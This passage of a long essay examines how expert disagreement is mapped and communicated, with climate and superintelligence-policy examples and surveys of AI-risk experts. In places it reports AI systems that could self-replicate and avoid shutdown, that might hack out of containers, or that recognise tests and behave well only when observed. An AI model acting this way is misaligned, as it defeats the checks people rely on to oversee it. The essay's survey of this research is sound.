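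The ranges overlap, so neither ranking is certain. If the ban turned out as badly as A fears (66) and full lifting as well as A hopes (75), full lifting would be the better choice even for A. However, as the energy studies showed, an overlap does not always mean the order could easily change. A's ranges for staged and full lifting overlap almost completely, but staged lifting would stay ahead if both options did well or badly for the same reason, such as whether safety techniques work. The notes on each score would help a reader judge whether the two options are linked in this way.

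Real participants would also differ in their scores. A third participant, C, might have the same weights as A but expect a ban to drive development into secret laboratories. C would therefore score the ban at only 30–60 for safety. The ban's total would fall to 26–54, and staged lifting, still at 40–76, would become C's first choice. A and C disagree about what a ban would do, so evidence about secret development might help them agree.

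They could also disagree about what belongs in the tables. One person might add a criterion for how widely people share power over the technology. Another might add an option, such as keeping the ban while funding narrower AI systems that do medical research. If many people added the same option, the organisers would have good reason to think their original three options were too few.

Suppose B adopts the principle that nobody may expose the public to a serious risk of extinction without the public's consent, and decides that full lifting violates it. B marks full lifting as unacceptable before scoring the other options. With the same weights as before, B's first choice is now staged lifting, at 40–66 against 31–49.5 for the ban. Someone else might rule out the ban because they think governments have no right to forbid research. In a large enough group, each option might be unacceptable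 to at least one participant.

### Limits of the method

Because the formula adds scores together, large benefits can make up for a catastrophe. Suppose B has no such principle but comes to believe that full lifting could end in human extinction, and cuts its pessimistic safety score from 10 to 0. The pessimistic total drops only from 45 to 42, which still beats staged lifting at 40. Following the manual's advice on weighting could correct this. If the bottom of the safety scale now stands for extinction, the difference between the worst and best options is enormous, and a weight of 0.3 is hard to defend. But B would have to notice the problem, or the interviewer would have to ask about it.

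The scores may also leave out a catastrophe. Coburn and colleagues tell interviewers to explain, if asked, that the two scores should cover what the participant thinks is "reasonably likely". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could fairly leave it out of the pessimistic score. Organisers of a study on superintelligence would do better to ask about unlikely disasters separately.

Another weakness of the pessimistic total is that it assumes an option does badly on every criterion at once, and some combinations of bad results are implausible. For example, a system that brings few benefits because it is not very capable would probably also be easier to control. The true range of outcomes could therefore be narrower than the one on the chart.

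The results also depend on who takes part. Coburn and colleagues aim to cover the range of reasonable views and do not claim that their participants represent the population. Reporting that "nine out of twelve experts" favoured an option would therefore be a mistake, because the organisers could have changed that figure by inviting different people. If they invite nobody with a particular view, readers may never learn that it exists.

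Midgley and Reynolds point out that the GM study involved only specialists, who mostly spoke to the researchers and not to one another. Since then, researchers have combined MCM with citizens' panels in projects on the shortage of kidneys for transplant and on geoengineering. Midgley and Reynolds also doubted that the method could suit people who believe that nature has rights, because they refuse to weigh those rights against benefits. The use of principles largely answers this objection, although someone who rejects all the core options will have little to do in the interview. Midgley and Reynolds also thought that the interviews and analysis took too long for MCM to be an everyday tool.

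Officials will naturally want to know which option came out best overall. The program can combine everyone's results, but Coburn and colleagues advise particular caution. Treating all participants equally is only one of several defensible choices, and others would probably give different answers. Averaging A and B shows what can go wrong:

| | Average of A and B |
|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 48.5–65.75 |
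| Staged lifting | 40–71 |
| Full lifting | 32.5–81.25 |

In the average, the ban comes first on the pessimistic totals and full lifting comes first on the optimistic ones. The average therefore describes someone whose choice depends on how optimistic they are, though neither A's nor B's choice does.

EJOLT, a project that published a guide to such methods for environmental campaigners, says MCM compares positions and may or may not produce a clear final ranking. A government would still need a decision rule to turn the map into a policy. In the invented example, it might pick staged lifting because both A and B put it second. That could be a sensible compromise, but neither A nor B has agreed that the second-placed option should win.

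## Does showing disagreement help or harm public decisions?

Oreskes and other defenders of consensus fear that companies will use a published map of disagreement to delay regulation that would cost them money. Stirling thinks a single verdict is easier for these companies to attack than a map. Psychologists have tested parts of both predictions, mostly by asking members of the public about climate change.

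### How companies profit from doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway describe how a few scientists helped industries cast doubt on research into tobacco smoke, global warming and other dangers. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Tobacco companies could delay new restrictions without proving that smoking was safe, as long as people thought scientists were undecided.

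Fossil fuel companies later copied the strategy, according to Cook, van der Linden and colleagues in *Why the 97% climate consensus is important*. In the early 1990s, when climate scientists were already coming to agree, the companies funded campaigns to confuse the public about that agreement. The industry's own documents show that it had known for decades that people were changing the climate, as Cook, Supran and colleagues point out in *America Misled* (2019). Frank Luntz, a market researcher, advised Republicans and President George W. Bush to question the scientists' agreement, because he expected this to reduce support for climate policy.

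Plural advice could make it easier to mislead the public. Suppose 18 members of a committee think a chemical causes cancer and two do not. If the committee publishes both views, the manufacturer can run an advertisement that quotes only the two. The quotations would be accurate, but readers would get the wrong idea of what scientists think.

Stirling has the opposite worry. If the committee announces that science has proved the chemical dangerous and doesn't mention the two dissenters, the manufacturer needs to find only one of them to discredit the whole report. If the report had already given the dissenters' reasons, the company would have no hidden disagreement to expose.

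Hoppe and Rödder, in *Speaking with one voice for climate science*, reviewed 106 publications on the IPCC and found arguments for and against presenting a consensus. Sarewitz thinks a claim of consensus leads people to expect infallibility, so a mistake can damage their confidence. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought politicians needed consensus reports because journalists kept "balancing" the conclusions of hundreds of scientists with the opinions of a few outliers. Hoppe and Rödder also surveyed 138 researchers in a German climate consortium in 2015. They found moderate support for the IPCC's policy of seeking consensus, with more support among traditional climate scientists than among researchers in other fields.

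Companies can use either tactic. Opponents of Dutch climate policy used a tactic like the one Stirling describes when they magnified the IPCC's mistakes. A committee can make both tactics harder by reporting that its members split 18 to two, because then no dissenters are hidden and journalists can check the advertisement against the count.

### The dispute over the 97% figure

In 2013, John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, and several colleagues published a review of the abstracts of thousands of climate papers. About two-thirds took no position on whether people were causing global warming. Of the rest, 97.1% stated or implied that people were. Barack Obama tweeted the result, and the figure became famous.

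In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann, Hulme and colleagues (2017) accepted that scientists agreed that people were warming the planet, but argued that campaigners were wrong to focus on publicising how many agreed. Knowing that number is not enough to decide what to do about warming, and scientists agree much less on some other questions, such as how far greenhouse gases explain the increase in Atlantic hurricanes. Pearce and his colleagues thought researchers should help the public debate which facts matter and what policies to adopt.

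They also thought that counting papers gave opponents something new to attack. When Cook's team re-examined a sample that Oreskes had used in 2004, it classed 28% of the papers as endorsing the consensus, while she had classed 75% that way. She had assumed that papers about the effects of warming, or ways to limit it, implicitly accepted that people caused it. Neither count included any papers that rejected the consensus, but the difference gave critics a reason to question the method.

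In separate replies, Oreskes and Cook agreed that climate policy needs more than public belief in a consensus, but they still wanted scientists to publicise it. Oreskes pointed out that "no consensus" was still "a contrarian talking point". Cook and colleagues wrote that only 13% of Americans knew that more than 90% of climate scientists agreed. They said that correcting this mistake did not rule out discussing policy, and that withholding the information would be unethical.

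Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017), in *A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging*, used the same 13% to argue the opposite. In polls that year, 58% of Americans thought people were the main cause of global warming, and 69% of registered voters wanted the United States to take part in the Paris climate agreement. Most held these views without knowing how widely scientists agreed. Pearce and his colleagues also found it odd that Oreskes and Cook cited fossil fuel companies' market research as evidence of how people make decisions.

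The polls show that people can support climate policy without knowing about the consensus, but not how many more would support it, or how much more strongly, if they did know. Cook and his colleagues were wrong to suggest that their opponents wanted to withhold the consensus, because Pearce and colleagues accept that it is sometimes worth stating. The remaining dispute is largely about how to use the public's limited attention. Pearce's group preferred exercises such as My2050, an online tool from the British government that let people design their own route to the country's 2050 carbon target and see the trade-offs.

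### Effects on belief and support for policy

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues call belief in a scientific consensus a "gateway belief". They theorize that when people learn that scientists agree about climate change, they become more convinced that it is real and caused by people, and more worried about it, which makes them more willing to support action.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agreed that people were changing the climate. Some then saw a message about the consensus, presented as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, and everyone estimated again at the end. The messages raised people's estimates by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

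The effect on support for action was much smaller, about half a point on a 100-point scale. This estimate comes from multiplying the published coefficients along each route from the message to support, then adding the results. The researchers randomly assigned the messages but not people's beliefs, so they could not be sure that changes in belief caused the change in support.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people online, ten times as many as the earlier experiment. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and a control group read an unrelated message. The table shows the differences between the two groups. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts *d*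 into the share of the control group who would score below the average person in the message group, if the scores followed a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | Share of control group below the message group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
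| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The last column would show 50% if the message had no effect. People learned what scientists thought, but their own beliefs changed only slightly, and the researchers found weak evidence that the message had no effect on support for action. A third group also read that 88% of climate scientists think climate change is a crisis, which made no further difference to belief, worry or support.

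The message corrected estimates most among people who distrusted climate scientists or were on the political right, probably because their estimates started lower. This is evidence against the fear that such messages polarise people. But the participants were not a representative sample of their countries, since 68% had a university degree.

*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and did find an increase in support for action. It estimated the effect that passes through people's other beliefs, whereas Većkalov and colleagues compared the groups' support directly. Both results could be right if the effect is real but very small.

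Kahan, a Yale researcher who studies how identity affects people's views of science, doubts that laboratory results will carry over to public debate. There, people hear competing messages and may treat a belief as a sign of which side they are on. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that their experiment may overstate the effect for this reason. They add that it used a single message, while a real campaign would repeat it many times.

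Some evidence also supports Oreskes's fear. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two online studies of 207 and 755 Americans. Misinformation lowered participants' estimates of scientific agreement, which in turn lowered their support for climate action. Cook and colleagues cite research in which telling people that experts disagreed reduced their support for environmental policy and vaccination.

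Misinformation about a strong consensus is very different from an accurate account of a real dispute. If experts are divided, people who hear about it may reasonably become less sure that a policy will work, and support for it may fall. That fall is harmful only if the policy deserved its earlier support.

### Effects on trust

People might also lose trust in scientists who admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In one, some people read that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Others also saw a range, "between 17,000 and 215,000", or a statement that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

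Across the four experiments, a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure (*d* = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in its source (−0.03). A vague verbal statement reduced trust more, both in the figure (−0.55) and in the source (−0.21). In the experiment on migration, a more contested subject, people's prior attitudes did not affect how they reacted to the uncertainty.

The researchers then ran a test in a live BBC News article. Some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered a survey, trust in the figure and in the statisticians was about the same with or without the range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later study in several countries, had similar results for a hospitalisation rate. Again, describing the uncertainty in words slightly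 reduced trust in the source, but giving a range did not.

These studies are encouraging for scientists who want to publish ranges, but they tested imprecise measurements, not disagreements between experts. Readers may accept that statisticians cannot count every unemployed person and still lose confidence in a panel whose members put the chance of a disaster anywhere from 1% to 99%. In experiments on conflict between experts, reports of disagreement have tended to make people's attitudes slightly less favourable but have had no clear effect on how credible they find the source.

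People also care who is disagreeing. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed short news articles to 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. In each article, a scientist made a claim and somebody else called it debatable. All three groups trusted the scientist more if the critic's expertise was in a different field. But only the students paid much attention to whether the critic had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that sold weight-loss pills.

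Every article in that study included a critic, so the researchers could not measure how much damage the criticism did. A direct test of Stirling's prediction would give one group a report that claims a consensus and another a report that describes an 18-to-two split and the reasons for it. Both groups would then read an interview with a dissenter. If Stirling is right, trust should fall further in the group that read the consensus report.

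People could react differently to expert disagreement about AI than to disagreement about climate science, because most have heard much less about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Before and after the talk, people rated AI's risk to human existence, their confidence in that rating, and the priority society should give to reducing the risk. Attendance was not randomized, and the survey did not compare a consensus statement with a map of disagreement. An experiment comparing the two would be cheap to run.

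### Officials and negotiators

Almost all of this evidence is about the public. It suggests that publishing a consensus does little to increase public support and that publishing a numerical range does little harm to trust. But Stirling's proposal is mainly for officials, and the IPCC writes for governments that negotiate with one another. Officials and governments have advisers who can read a long report, so a selective quotation may mislead them less. They also have interests to defend, so they could use a minority view as an excuse for a position they already hold.

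The main evidence about negotiators comes from historical cases. Pearce and colleagues discuss the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted ozone-damaging chemicals. Before the negotiations, few people expected an ambitious treaty, although some scientists claimed a consensus that the ozone layer would thin in the long run. Then researchers unexpectedly discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. Large chemical companies and the European Community also reversed their positions. Pearce and colleagues credit the treaty more to these events than to agreement among scientists, who could not yet explain the hole.

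Other accounts of the treaty, including one by Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme at the time, give scientific consensus a much larger role. The ozone hole was itself a scientific discovery, so the case is poor evidence that science was unimportant. It suggests that governments can act on an alarming observation before scientists agree on its cause. It is weaker evidence on whether a report describing the scientists' disagreements would have delayed the treaty, because nobody can rerun the negotiations with a different report.

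Politicians may also adopt a policy for reasons unrelated to the consensus. Rick Perry did not accept the scientific consensus on climate change, but he heavily promoted wind power as governor of Texas, and the state became the country's largest producer. To test how officials use different kinds of advice, researchers could give serving officials either a single verdict or a set of conditional views on an invented problem, then compare their decisions and stated reasons.

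### Telling honest disagreement from manufactured doubt

People disagree honestly when they draw different conclusions from the evidence and would change their minds if the evidence changed. People manufacture doubt when they invent or exaggerate disagreement to influence a decision, and they can use an honest dispute to do it. Pearce and colleagues point out that scientists really did disagree about an apparent pause in global warming. Anyone who wanted to delay climate policy could exaggerate the importance of that debate, even though fossil fuel companies did not invent it.

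A panel could ask dissenters for specific reasons. A toxicologist who says the studies left out children has given a reason others can check. "We need more research" is too vague, because someone could say it about any subject.

The panel could also ask everyone to disclose their interests, including jobs, shares, research funding and strong public commitments to one side. An interest does not make someone wrong, and excluding everyone who has one might leave out people who know the technology best. The panel should look for agreement among people who don't share the same interest, as in Miller's passive-smoking example. It should do this itself rather than leave it to readers, since two of the three groups in the van Antwerpen study largely ignored vested interests.

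Dissenters could also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Someone acting in bad faith might name something impossible, such as proof that a chemical has never harmed anyone, so the panel should ask for evidence that researchers could realistically obtain. It should later check whether the dissenter changed position once that evidence was available. This works only for factual claims. Participants A and B in the invented mapping example were sincere, but neither could have named a finding that would change their weights.

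The most convincing sign of manufactured doubt is a gap between what a company knows privately and what it says in public. Researchers found such a gap in the fossil fuel industry's documents, but only after decades of delay. Regulators could look for one much earlier if they had the power to demand companies' internal research.

### Why AI companies' interests are harder to read

Tobacco companies had an obvious interest in making cigarettes seem safe. AI companies' interests are more mixed. Playing down the dangers of its systems may help a company avoid regulation and reassure customers. But warning about the dangers of its next system also advertises how powerful that system will be, which may attract investors. A company might even welcome strict rules if smaller competitors could not afford to follow them.

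An outsider cannot correct for bias by assuming that AI companies always understate the danger, because an employee could have a financial reason both to exaggerate what a system can do and to understate the chance of losing control of it. People outside the companies can have interests too. A researcher at a safety organisation may depend on donors who are worried about AI, and an academic may have spent years arguing that the worries are absurd.

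At least some of the disagreement seems sincere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two broad viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. A panel that dismissed people with either view as paid lobbyists would lose information.

Asking for reasons and evidence is more useful here than guessing at motives. If a company's scientists say a system cannot escape its operators' control, the panel can ask which tests they ran, what result would have worried them and whether outsiders can repeat the work. It can ask similar questions of scientists who say the system is dangerous.

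A ban on superintelligence that lasted until scientists agreed would also change who gains from doubt. Companies that wanted to build it would gain from agreement, while doubt would help rivals who were behind in the technology, or people who opposed it for other reasons. The panel would therefore need to check claims of agreement as carefully as claims of disagreement.

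## What AI experts disagree about, and whether evidence could settle it

Whether AI experts who sincerely disagree can come to agree depends partly on what divides them. If they disagree about facts, research could help them agree, and scientists might one day reach the consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. If they disagree about values, or about which question to ask, they could accept all the same evidence and still disagree. Researchers have studied what divides them through a survey, an eight-week debate between forecasters, and an analysis of podcast interviews using language models.

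### Familiarity with safety research

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the "tool" and "agent" viewpoints among AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Field used the language model Claude to pick out objections from 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to standard arguments about existential risk, then turned the most common objections into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the results for five of the statements. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

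| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
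| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers rated the statements differently from the other experts, but their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them gave ratings. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single Cambridge fellowship.

Field's two viewpoints are groups of statements, not of people. Ratings of the statements in each group tended to rise and fall together, with correlations of at least 0.25, so one person can hold parts of both viewpoints. At least a fifth of respondents must have done so, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstated those risks.

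Respondents to the survey also reported how well they knew certain technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the safety literature tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

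Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing AI safety research. If so, better teaching might produce more agreement. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

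Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. Each respondent read a short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their opinions barely changed whichever they read. But a five-minute text is a weak test of what education can do, and eight weeks of argument is a much better one.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk. Its 2022 tournament included specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that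 the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" AI experts. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

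Both groups' estimates still hardly changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Experts on other subjects are similarly stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents, and about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs.

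The two groups agreed on more than these estimates suggest, and a large part of their dispute is about speed. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group put the date when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045, and the sceptics put it at 2450.

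Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. For 33 questions that should have answers by 2030, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of a catastrophe after a "yes", and the researchers calculated the chance of a catastrophe after a "no". One of the best cruxes was whether the AI evaluator METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if evaluators found this, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups' typical forecasts of catastrophe only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

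Mathematics gives one reason why evidence may do so little. A person's current forecast is the average of the forecasts they would make after a "yes" and after a "no" to some other question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both sides give "yes" the same probability, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to be, on average, at least as large after the answer as it is now. They can expect the answer to bring them closer only if they give "yes" different probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years while disagreeing about extinction, so short-term results could do little to resolve that disagreement.

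Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because sensible people tend to change their minds when there is surprising new evidence. But if experts follow one another, they could quickly reach a consensus that an outsider could learn little from, as in the earlier example of a shared flaw.

The study involved only 22 people, so its medians could easily have come out differently. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, paid for the study, and Open Philanthropy staff referred many of the concerned participants. Even so, the study shows that thoughtful people can understand each other's arguments about AI risk and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

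### Sorting the arguments

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives, to find where the arguments diverge. The paper was first released in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

They used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and to break the arguments into conclusions and premises. The models labelled each premise as one of five types. For existential risk, the researchers then formed 9,182 pairs, each matching an optimistic conclusion with a pessimistic one from another speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the models judged that the two conclusions were incompatible. They looked for the premises that clashed in these pairs and marked a clash as a "root" if it did not depend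 on another clash. The shares below are averages over pairs, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the other four.

| Type of premise | Form | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | "X leads to Y" | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | "X will happen" | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | "X is or was the case" | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | "X is good or bad" | 16.6% | 11.1% |
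| Definitional | "X means Y" | About 5% | About 4% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. Speakers stated many facts but rarely disagreed about them, and they disagreed about values even less often.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it near zero. According to the models' analysis, the two disagree at root about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to new technologies is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance.

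Other AI debates have a different mix of disagreements. Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs were over forecasts. On AI companions, about a third were over values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person, although that sample was too small to rule out chance.

#### How reliable the labels are

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. On existential risk, all three agreed on whether the two conclusions in a pair conflicted for 86% of pairs. DeepSeek and Claude found the same clash of premises about 74% of the time, and when they did, they gave it the same label 85% of the time. If they had assigned the five labels at random, in the proportions in the table, they would have agreed only about 28% of the time, so the labelling is fairly consistent.

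Consistent labels can still be wrong, because different models may make the same mistakes. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with model-written summaries, and they did not check which premises clashed or how the models had labelled the clashes. Some labels are debatable. For example, the models treated Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance as a factual claim, though it is nearly the definition of an existential risk.

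The method probably also understates disagreement about framing. Koçak and colleagues discarded pairs in which the speakers talked about different things or differed only in emphasis. If one guest talks about extinction and another replies that low wages deserve more attention, their conclusions don't contradict each other, so the method doesn't count the dispute.

Values may be missing for a similar reason. The speakers were arguing about how dangerous AI is, and almost everyone opposes extinction. A debate about how much risk to accept in return for new medicines would have revealed more disagreement about values. The speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. The researchers reply that the forecasters debated long enough for hidden values to become clear, and the result was similar. But those forecasters were also mainly estimating a probability,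 not choosing a policy.

### Three positions and their assumptions

A map of disagreement about advanced AI would need to cover at least three current positions. They rest on different assumptions about what will happen and what matters.

**Superintelligence may soon escape control.** Supporters of this view assume that AI will keep improving quickly, that many different goals would lead a system to resist interference, and that companies in a race will not be careful enough. Many of the concerned forecasters reasoned from the fact that the arrival of humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents. If AI becomes much more capable than people, they expect people to lose power in the same way, perhaps with no chance to correct the mistake. The Statement on Superintelligence follows naturally from these assumptions.

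**AI is transformative, but institutions set the pace.** In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They want governments to ask whether trials could be made faster, while others either ignore the obstacle or accept it as fixed. They also think that making AI systems behave as intended is only one defence among many, and that society's ability to withstand harm is the most neglected. Bommasani is the researcher who wanted NeurIPS to organise scientific consensus. Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of this paper's position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

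**The idea of general superintelligence misdirects policy.** Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term in a grant proposal to tie together various research problems, and people now apply it to software for predicting protein shapes, playing chess and matching faces. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that researchers disagree about what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object that pursuing autonomous machines that outperform people concentrates power in an engineering elite. They prefer systems that help people work together.

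Bender's argument is strongest against loose talk about "AI" as a whole. It is weaker against the leading models of 2026, because a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. A system could also be dangerous even if nobody had a good definition of intelligence.

| | Loss of control | Institutions set the pace | Superintelligence misdirects policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits AI's effects? | Perhaps nothing, once it is capable enough | People, organisations and rules | The choices of those who build and use particular systems |
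| What is the main worry? | A failure nobody can reverse | Institutions that don't adapt | Concentrated power and harm from existing products |
| What should come first? | Slowing or stopping development | Reform and resilience | Technology that supports people |

The first two positions differ mostly over causes and forecasts, so evidence could bring their supporters closer. Supporters of the third partly object to the question itself. Someone who thinks "AGI" is a confused idea cannot easily say when it will arrive, and a survey that asks for a date has no good way to record that objection. In Field's survey, views like this appeared mainly in the written comments. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

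### What the evidence of 2026 has narrowed

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer on how much AI is likely to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's regular panel in April and May. Panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17.

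The panellists have had good reason to revise their forecasts. They also predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The date of AGI is still in dispute. The panel used a demanding definition: an affordable AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming they do agree, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' forecasts covered a wide span of years, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

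Forecasters who expect AGI much sooner have also changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. People who take evidence seriously revise their forecasts like this, but it also means that a consensus on timing might not last a year.

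Being right about the pace of AI also does not show who is right about its dangers. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

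Supporters of the first two positions now agree that AI is improving fast, but they disagree about which improvements count. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. They are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, because a system that could improve itself might greatly speed up progress. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, so evidence could soon settle this part of the dispute.

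Evidence has also changed the argument about whether AI agents break their instructions. Researchers now have so many examples that even critics of the "rogue AI" story accept them. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, calls rogue AI stories "a vessel for fear" that does not help anyone find realistic policies (*Big AI to humanity*, 2026). But he also writes that AI systems could plausibly hack their way out of their containers and that this is already happening.

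These incidents fit two different interpretations. Someone worried about losing control of AI sees early versions of a system that resists its operators. Butterick sees badly aligned products, and thinks they are much more likely to cause a catastrophe than an AI with malign intentions.

The dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy over second chances is even harder to settle. People have recovered from the failures of AI agents so far, and LeCun could cite each recovery as evidence for his view. Yampolskiy could answer that these systems were too weak to cause an irreversible failure, and only such a failure would prove him right.

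### Tests that models can recognise

Researchers test AI systems before companies release them, rather than wait for a disaster to reveal the dangers. These tests are less useful if a model can detect them, because a model that behaves well only when observed would pass. The output of current models sometimes includes remarks that a scenario looks like a test.

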